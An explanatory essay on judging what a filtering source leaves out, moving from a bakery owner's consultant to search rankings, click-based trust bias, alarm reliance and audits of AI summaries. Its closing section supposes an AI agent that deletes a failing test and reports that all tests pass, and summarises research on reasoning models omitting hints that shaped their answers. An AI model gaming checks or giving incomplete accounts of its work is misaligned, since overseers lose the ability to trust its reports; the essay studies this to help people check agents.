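Suppose the bakery owner also gets a newsletter from her trade association, and it tells her about 30 relevant notices. The consultant had sent her 24 of them. He therefore found 24/30, or 80%, of the relevant notices in the newsletter. If he is equally good at finding the others, his recall is 80%, and the 40 that he found are 80% of the total. The usual formula gives the same answer:

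estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

| | In the newsletter | Not in the newsletter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent by the consultant | 24 | 16 |
| Not sent by the consultant | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

Together they alerted her to 46 relevant notices, so she has probably missed about 4. The newsletter's recall is 24/40, or 60%. Chance alone makes these figures uncertain, since finding 24 out of 30 is compatible with the consultant's recall being anywhere from 61% to 92%.

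A worse error occurs when both sources miss the same notices. If there were really 100 relevant notices, but 50 came from an agency that neither the consultant nor the association follows, the owner would see the same numbers and still calculate a total of 50. The consultant's recall would be 40%, half of what the owner thinks. She couldn't detect the error from the overlap, because neither source includes any of that agency's notices.

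Sources with different specialities cause the opposite error. If the consultant concentrates on tax and the newsletter on food safety, they might have only 10 notices in common. The formula would then give a total of 120 relevant notices and put the consultant's recall at 33%. But if the two sources together found every relevant notice, the total was only 60 and his recall was 67%.

So a large overlap can mean that both sources are thorough or that both are narrow. The owner can look for a third source that gets its information in a different way, perhaps a baker in another town who deals with the agencies directly. If the baker knows of 20 relevant notices and the owner has heard of 18 of them, the estimate of 50 looks plausible. If she has heard of only 10, the estimate is probably far too low.

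The consultant can defeat the comparison by subscribing to the newsletter and forwarding everything in it. All 30 of its relevant notices will then appear on his list, and his recall will look like 100%, however many other relevant notices he misses. The owner would do better not to tell him which source she is comparing him with. Even that won't help if one person controls the information. Someone buying a used car, for example, may find that only the seller knows what was left out of its history.

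### Planting relevant items

The owner can also test the consultant with notices she already knows are relevant. Suppose she has heard of 20 from other bakers and, without telling him, waits to see which ones he sends. If he sends 14, she can estimate that he sends 70% of relevant notices (his recall), with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. If he also sent 40 relevant notices that weren't part of the test, there were probably about 57 such notices in total (40/0.7), so he missed about 17 of them.

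The arithmetic is the same as for two sources, but she can choose what to include. If she is mainly worried about tax, she can use 20 notices about tax to measure his coverage of it. People who supply the material themselves can insert invented items. Airports test luggage screeners this way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to some of the X-ray images.

This check is limited to items that someone already knows are relevant, and those are often easy to find. The 20 notices that other bakers talk about are probably prominent, so a consultant who finds 70% of them may find far fewer of the obscure ones. The owner also can't plant a notice whose relevance would never occur to her, though she may have hired him mainly to spot such notices.

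Testing a source with invented items can also do harm. A patient who invents a symptom to see whether her doctor mentions a particular disease may end up with a prescription she doesn't need. It is safer for her to keep quiet about something true that she already knows, such as the fact that grapefruit can interact with her cholesterol drug, and see whether he brings it up. If he doesn't, she should ask about it before she leaves, since he may have a good reason for not mentioning it.

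A source that recognises the planted items can pass the test without doing its job any better. Suppose the consultant normally finds half of the relevant notices, but he realises that ten of the 20 planted ones come from a magazine that the owner reads. He sends those ten and finds five of the others, so he scores 75% though his real recall is 50%. He could also pass any test of recall by forwarding all 1,000 notices. If 59 of them are relevant, his precision falls to 6% and she has to read everything herself again, so she should measure his precision too.

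### When a check is worth the trouble

Like the hiker's forecast, a check is worth having only if it could change what someone does, and it also has to be worth the time it takes. Suppose each relevant notice the consultant misses costs the bakery 30 euros on average, and the owner thinks he is equally likely to miss 5 or 35 a year. The missed notices would cost her 150 or 1,050 euros, or 600 on average. A service that misses nothing would cost her 700 euros more than the consultant does, so without a check she should keep him.

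If she reads 100 of the notices he discarded and finds at least two relevant ones, she should switch. If he misses 35 relevant notices a year, she has a 90% chance of switching, which would save her 350 euros. If he misses only 5, she has a 9% chance of switching, which would cost her 550 euros. On average, the check gains her about 130 euros in the first year. At two minutes a notice, the sample takes a little over three hours to read, so the check is worthwhile if she values her time at less than about 40 euros an hour.

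If the thorough service cost 2,000 euros more, she would keep the consultant even knowing that he missed 35 notices a year, so she wouldn't need to check his discards to decide whether to replace him. She might still read a few and show him the relevant ones, because he can't learn what she needs from discarded notices that neither of them rereads.

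## Do people trust search engines and AI assistants more than their selections deserve?

Someone who uses a search engine depends on it much as the bakery owner depends on her consultant. The search engine picks ten pages out of what may be millions, and she seldom looks at the others. An AI assistant narrows the selection further by using some of those pages to give her a single answer. Whether she trusts such a system too much depends partly on what she thinks its selection means.

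### What does a place at the top of the list mean?

Elgesem (2008), in *Search engines and the public use of reason*, treats a list of search results as testimony that these pages are the most relevant ones available for the query, not that their contents are true. On his view, the user has to assess this testimony as a judge would, by considering how credible the witness is and how likely the statement was to begin with. This means combining what she knows about the search engine with what she knows about the subject.

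A user can easily judge whether search results are relevant if she wants the lyrics of Bob Dylan's "Like a Rolling Stone", because she will know when she has found them. Judging relevance is much harder when she is learning about a disease that is new to her. Even then, Elgesem thinks, she can compare the results with her background knowledge and the wording of her query. If the results look irrelevant, the only problem may be her choice of search words.

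She can learn from such comparisons only if the search company is honest. Suppose she searches for help with back pain and finds mostly private clinics. If clinics can secretly pay for a high position, she can't tell whether she worded the query badly or the clinics paid. She also can't tell whether advice about exercise is missing from the web or just far down the list. Elgesem concludes that search companies must publish their policies and follow them. He doesn't think they must publish the details of their algorithms, because spammers would use these to push their own pages up and make everyone's results worse.

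In *“Google Told Me So!” On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*, Narayanan and De Cremer (2022) argue that people treat Google as if it were asserting whatever its top results assert. They compare this to a case in which Betty asks her friend Ashish whether climate change is real. He hands her a pile of articles with the most useful ones on top, and she reads the first few and believes them. Ashish hasn't asserted anything about the climate, but his ordering has shaped what Betty believes.

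They call this "bent testimony", a term the philosopher Regina Rini introduced for social media posts that people share without making clear whether they agree with them. They claim only that users act as if search engines testify, not that search engines really do. Google adds to the confusion by sometimes describing its rankings as a guide to what is useful and sometimes to what is trustworthy.

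Users see more than the order of search results, because each result comes with a preview and the name of a website. Narayanan and De Cremer use the example of a translucent box to argue that users may still have to trust the order. If a friend hands you a box in which something small and dark is moving and tells you it is a beetle, you can see that it isn't a butterfly, but you need your friend's word that it is a beetle. Similarly, someone looking for the Paris Agreement can ignore a travel guide to Paris, but she may have no way of her own to choose between several serious-looking pages about the climate.

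Google has described its results as a "reflection of the content publicly available on the web", which suggests that a search engine is only a filter and isn't responsible for what the pages say. Narayanan and De Cremer find this unreasonable because most people use search engines as if the top results came with an endorsement, but users may be wrong about that. Another of their examples, an imaginary website called Xoogle that sends each visitor to a random page, makes a better reply. Unlike Xoogle, Google ranks pages by criteria that people at the company chose, so it can't disclaim responsibility for the order.

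Elgesem's description therefore seems the most accurate. A high position in the results is evidence that a page is on topic. It is weaker evidence that the page is true, since a page promoting lemon juice as a cure for cancer is on topic for someone who searches for that cure. It is hardly any evidence that the results include everything the user needs.

### Serving what users want or what they need

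In 2011 the researcher Safiya Noble searched the web for "black girls", looking for things to do with her teenage nieces, and the top results were all highly sexualised. The simplest way to grade a search engine is by how well it satisfies its users. By that standard, a defender could say that the search engine had worked well because most people who typed those words wanted pornography.

Some philosophers reply that user satisfaction can't be the only standard for judging a search engine. They think a search engine should work out what question the user is asking and find pages that help answer it. A page is relevant to a question if it narrows down the possible answers. The words "black girls" could stand for many questions, and a search engine that always takes them as a request for pornography makes everything else about black girls harder to find. Such a search engine is like a transport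 system that runs well but leaves out part of the city. Users may not notice what is missing, because people often search for a subject when they know little about it.

Noble could complain without this argument, since the results didn't give her what she wanted. The argument matters more when users do get what they want. In 2016 Google stopped suggesting "are Jews evil" to people who had begun to type a query about Jews. The change probably frustrated some users, but it didn't necessarily make the search engine worse. Moral standards alone could explain why, however. The case for a separate standard of relevance is weakest when a query is ambiguous, because someone has to decide which question it expresses before anyone can say which pages answer it. Defenders of the standard accept that this decision depends partly on values.

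Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, describe four roles that a search engine could play, which they modelled on an older account of how doctors can treat patients:

| Role | What the user gets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer Servant | Whatever matches the words of the query | Keyword searches with AND, OR and NOT |
| Librarian | What she is probably looking for, judging by such things as her location, her earlier searches and other users' clicks | Most web searches |
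| Journalist | The same, with enough balance and context for a basic understanding | Bing's answers that give several perspectives on whether hot yoga is good for you |
| Teacher | What the system treats as correct and good for her, with harmful or trivial pages pushed down or removed | A health authority's page fixed at the top for "covid cases today" |

The roles range from serving what users want to serving what is good for them or for society, or roughly from subjective to objective relevance. Coghlan and colleagues don't say which role is best. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Librarian would have respected people's right to decide what to read, while a Teacher might have protected them from dangerous advice. Coghlan and colleagues think some AI assistants already act like Teachers, because they compose an answer from part of the available information and ignore the rest.

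The role also affects what a user can conclude when results are missing. A keyword search returns every document in its collection that matches. If a lawyer searches a company's files for "brake AND failure" and finds nothing, she knows that no file contains both words, though a file might still say that the car "didn't stop". But if a Teacher shows a patient no pages in favour of a treatment, the patient can't tell from the results whether there are none or the system has hidden them.

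Search companies have interests of their own. In 2012 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that Google's interests mostly match those of its users, because people prefer a search engine that works well and Google earns more from advertising when more people use it. De Villiers-Botha disagrees in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*. She argues that advertising rewards Google for showing people what they seem to want, which may not be reliable, and that Google has enough data about each user to do this.

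Simpson had already noticed a milder problem with personalised results. Suppose every page about important philosophers is accurate, but a search engine puts those about Germans first and those about the French last. Few people read beyond the first page of results, so a careful user could come away thinking that France had produced no important philosophers. De Villiers-Botha thinks personalisation can also move unreliable pages up. She shows that Google has a motive and the means to do this, but not how often it happens. She is surely right, though, that ordinary users would struggle to notice, because they don't see other people's results.

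### Do users follow the order or their own judgement?

In 2007 Bing Pan and colleagues published an experiment that tracked American college students' eyes during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw them with the top two secretly swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly favoured results in high positions, even when those results were irrelevant to the task, according to Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski's *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018).

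Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany in April 2016 with 25 students. In the group that saw the original order, about 80% of first clicks went to the top result. When that result was moved to second place, its share fell to about 55%, and at the bottom it fell to about 50%. Students who saw the reversed list spent 38 seconds on the page, compared with 17 seconds for those who saw the original order. So position affected their clicks, but many students noticed that something was wrong and looked for a better result.

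The students also rated how relevant each result was. Position influenced where they looked more than relevance did, but relevance influenced what they clicked much more than position did. Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that users had become more independent since 2007.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Most of the German students were studying library and information management or a related subject, and may have taken courses on web searching. They also rated the results after doing each task, so they may have rated pages highly because they had chosen them, whereas Pan's team used outside judges. The tasks had definite answers, such as the homepage of Hamburg's zoo or the year a clinic opened. In such searches, as Elgesem says, people know when they have found what they want. The students might have relied more on the order of the results if they had been learning about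 an unfamiliar disease.

The students in the 2007 experiment may have been acting reasonably. Suppose a student knows from experience that the top result is four times as likely as the second to be the best one, but a quick look at the two previews favours the second by three to one. If one of the two is the best, the odds are still 4 to 3, or 57%, that it is the top one, so she should click on it. She goes wrong only because the researchers have changed the order without telling her. Such experiments show how much people trust a ranking, but they can't show that people trust ordinary rankings too much.

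### How clicks can keep the wrong page on top

Search engines also use clicks to adjust their rankings automatically, as Schultheiß and colleagues point out, and Coghlan and colleagues call earlier users' clicks one of the most informative sources for estimating relevance. But if people click on a page partly because it is at the top, their clicks are misleading evidence that it belongs there.

Researchers have long corrected for the fact that users look at high positions more often. In *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2019), Aman Agarwal and colleagues argued that this isn't enough. Among the results that users do look at, they are more likely to think a result relevant if it has a high position, because they trust the ranking. The model they proposed can be written as

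P(click) = θₖ × [ε⁺ₖ × γ + ε⁻ₖ × (1 − γ)]

Here k is the position, θₖ is the chance that a user looks at a result there, and γ is the chance that the page is relevant. ε⁺ₖ is the chance that a user who looks at a relevant result clicks on it, and ε⁻ₖ is the same chance for an irrelevant result. Trust in the ranking makes both ε⁺ₖ and ε⁻ₖ higher near the top.

Suppose page A is relevant to 40% of the people who type a certain query, and page B to 60%. Everyone looks at the top result, and 40% of users look at the fifth. At the top, users who look click on 95% of relevant results and 40% of irrelevant ones. In fifth place, they click on 80% and 10%. An engineer who corrects only for how often people look would divide the share of users who click by the share who look:

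| Order | Page | Users who click | Estimated relevance | True relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A first, B fifth | A | 62% | 62% | 40% |
| | B | 21% | 52% | 60% |
| B first, A fifth | B | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| | A | 15% | 38% | 40% |

Whichever of two results starts at the top looks better and stays there, so the clicks seem to confirm the starting order. Collecting more clicks won't help, because the error doesn't come from having too few.

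The engineer can escape this loop by showing a few randomly chosen users the other order. She can then compare the pages in the same position, where 73% of users click B and only 62% click A. This is like sampling the items that a source discarded, but some users will get a worse list. If she knows how much users trust each position, she can instead solve the equation for γ, which gives 40% for A and 60% for B.

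Neither remedy helps with a page that the search engine never shows, because nobody can click on it. Clicks also reflect what looked worth opening to searchers. If a page about the risks of a diet has a dull title, a search engine that learns only from clicks will rank it lower, however much dieters need to read it.

### Acting on a warning and relying on silence

Research on alarms helps show why trust in what a source reports can differ from trust in what it leaves out. In 2001 Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automated systems, distinguished complying with a warning system from relying on it. People comply when they act on a warning, and rely on the system when they take no precautions because it is silent.

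Suppose a pharmacist's software checks 1,000 prescriptions, ten of which are dangerous. She can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Dangerous prescriptions it catches | False alarms | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| Strict | 5 | 10 | 33% | 0.5% |

With the sensitive setting, she has good reason to relax when the software is silent, but most of its warnings will waste her time. With the strict setting, she should take warnings more seriously, but silence is four to five times as risky. So false alarms should make her less willing to act on warnings, and misses less willing to rely on silence.

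People don't fully separate their trust in an aid's warnings from their trust in its silence. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults in a simulated system. When the aid missed faults, students seemed to rely less on its silence but still acted on its warnings. When it raised false alarms, they became less willing to do either. Perhaps frequent false alarms made the aid seem generally bad, but they give little reason to doubt its silence, as with the doctor who also warned patients without an interaction.

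An irrelevant search result is like a false alarm, and a relevant page missing from the results is like a miss. Users see the irrelevant results but rarely discover the misses, whereas someone monitoring a machine usually finds out about a missed fault when the machine breaks down. A fluent answer from an AI assistant may contain nothing that looks irrelevant. If frequent false alarms make people doubt that no alarm means no fault, users who see nothing irrelevant in an assistant's answer may be too ready to trust that it left out nothing relevant.

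### Do users check AI answers?

Google now often places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above its ordinary results. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page included an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

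These figures don't show how many clicks the summaries prevented, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of query than for others. They also don't show that people trusted the summaries too much, since someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has no need to visit a website. But people who almost never open the sources will seldom if ever find out what a summary left out.

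In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked where 36 people looked during ten search tasks. The sessions took place in November and December 2025 and used copies of Google pages from January 2025. On average, participants looked at the AI Overview for 27 seconds and at the ten ordinary results for 15 seconds in total, although the results contained almost three times as many words. They read the ordinary results much as people did in earlier studies, starting at the top and paying less attention further down.

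Allawati and colleagues also asked about trust, since people can look at something for longer without trusting it more. Of the 33 people who answered, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 found the AI Overview more trustworthy, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference. Eight people mentioned needing to check what the AI told them. One gave a reason for distrust that concerned selection: "what search results it summarizes I don't know".

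Nearly all the participants who trusted the AI Overview more mentioned its convenience. Convenience is a pragmatic reason, like Lucy's reason for letting John choose the wine, so it doesn't make a summary more likely to be accurate or complete. The study left out tasks about health and politics, so it can't show whether people are more careful when a mistake would be serious. Allawati and colleagues also had to remove the source links from the AI Overviews for technical reasons, so participants could check a summary only against the ordinary results.

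Some people also appear to trust AI assistants less than the assistants deserve. In *A new era of online search*, 1,526 people in the United States used either ChatGPT or Google for practical search tasks. Those with ChatGPT were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, yet participants said they preferred Google. ChatGPT users also relied much less on original web sources, which evidently did them little harm on tasks with a correct solution. Relying less on those sources would matter more to someone deciding about an operation, because she may get a correct answer to her question and never hear about an alternative she didn't know to ask about.

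### What do AI answers leave out?

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers collected that spring from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was missing, misleading or incorrect sources, which affected 31% of the answers. They also found major problems with accuracy in 20% and too little context in 14%. An answer could have more than one of these problems.

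The figure for context comes closest to measuring omissions, but it depends on what journalists think a reader needs to know. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since people who get their news from an AI assistant may stop visiting the broadcasters' websites. Without a similar audit of short news items written by people, it is hard to know how much of the missing context is due to AI and how much to brevity.

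In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts, which leaves less to the judges' opinions. They looked for conclusions that were broader than those in the originals. A paper might report that a drug lowered blood pressure in the patients in a trial, while the summary says that the drug lowers blood pressure. If all the patients were under 50, a woman of 80 couldn't tell from the summary that she had reason to be careful.

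ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B made such overgeneralisations in 26% to 73% of cases. When Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with the same kind of summary written by human experts, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries. The news audit lacked this comparison with humans. The result suggests that brevity alone doesn't explain the overgeneralisations.

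Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more. So a user who adds "be accurate" to her request may get a less careful summary and trust it more. She would probably do better to ask who took part in the study being summarised and what its limits were, because she can then see whether the answer includes them. All the models tested have successors, and the rates may have changed. But the newer models tested tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones, so we can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

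A missing qualification is particularly hard to notice because the sentence reads well without it. A user may recognize a wrong date, and a broken link is obvious once followed, but nothing in "the drug lowers blood pressure" suggests that the original mentioned an age limit. Low rates of checking are therefore more worrying for questions about medical research than for questions about how long to boil an egg, even if the same person trusts both answers equally.

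### When an AI system reports on its own work

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also choose what to report about their own work. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent deletes the test and reports that all tests now pass. The report is true, but it omits the deletion, which the programmer needed to know about.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied a related kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each question was asked with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. One would expect an honest account of the reasoning to mention a hint that changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of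 the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Both are older models, and written reasoning isn't the same as a report to a user, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents in 2026 leave out their failures. But the researchers also found that reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. So a user could be badly wrong to assume that an agent's long, detailed report leaves nothing out.

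The programmer has an advantage over a patient who wonders what her doctor didn't mention, because a computer can record which files an agent changed and which commands it ran. The programmer can pick a few steps from this record and check whether the agent's report mentions them. She can also look for deleted tests every time, since she knows they matter. The record has to come from the computer itself, because if the agent writes it, a deleted test may be missing from the record too.
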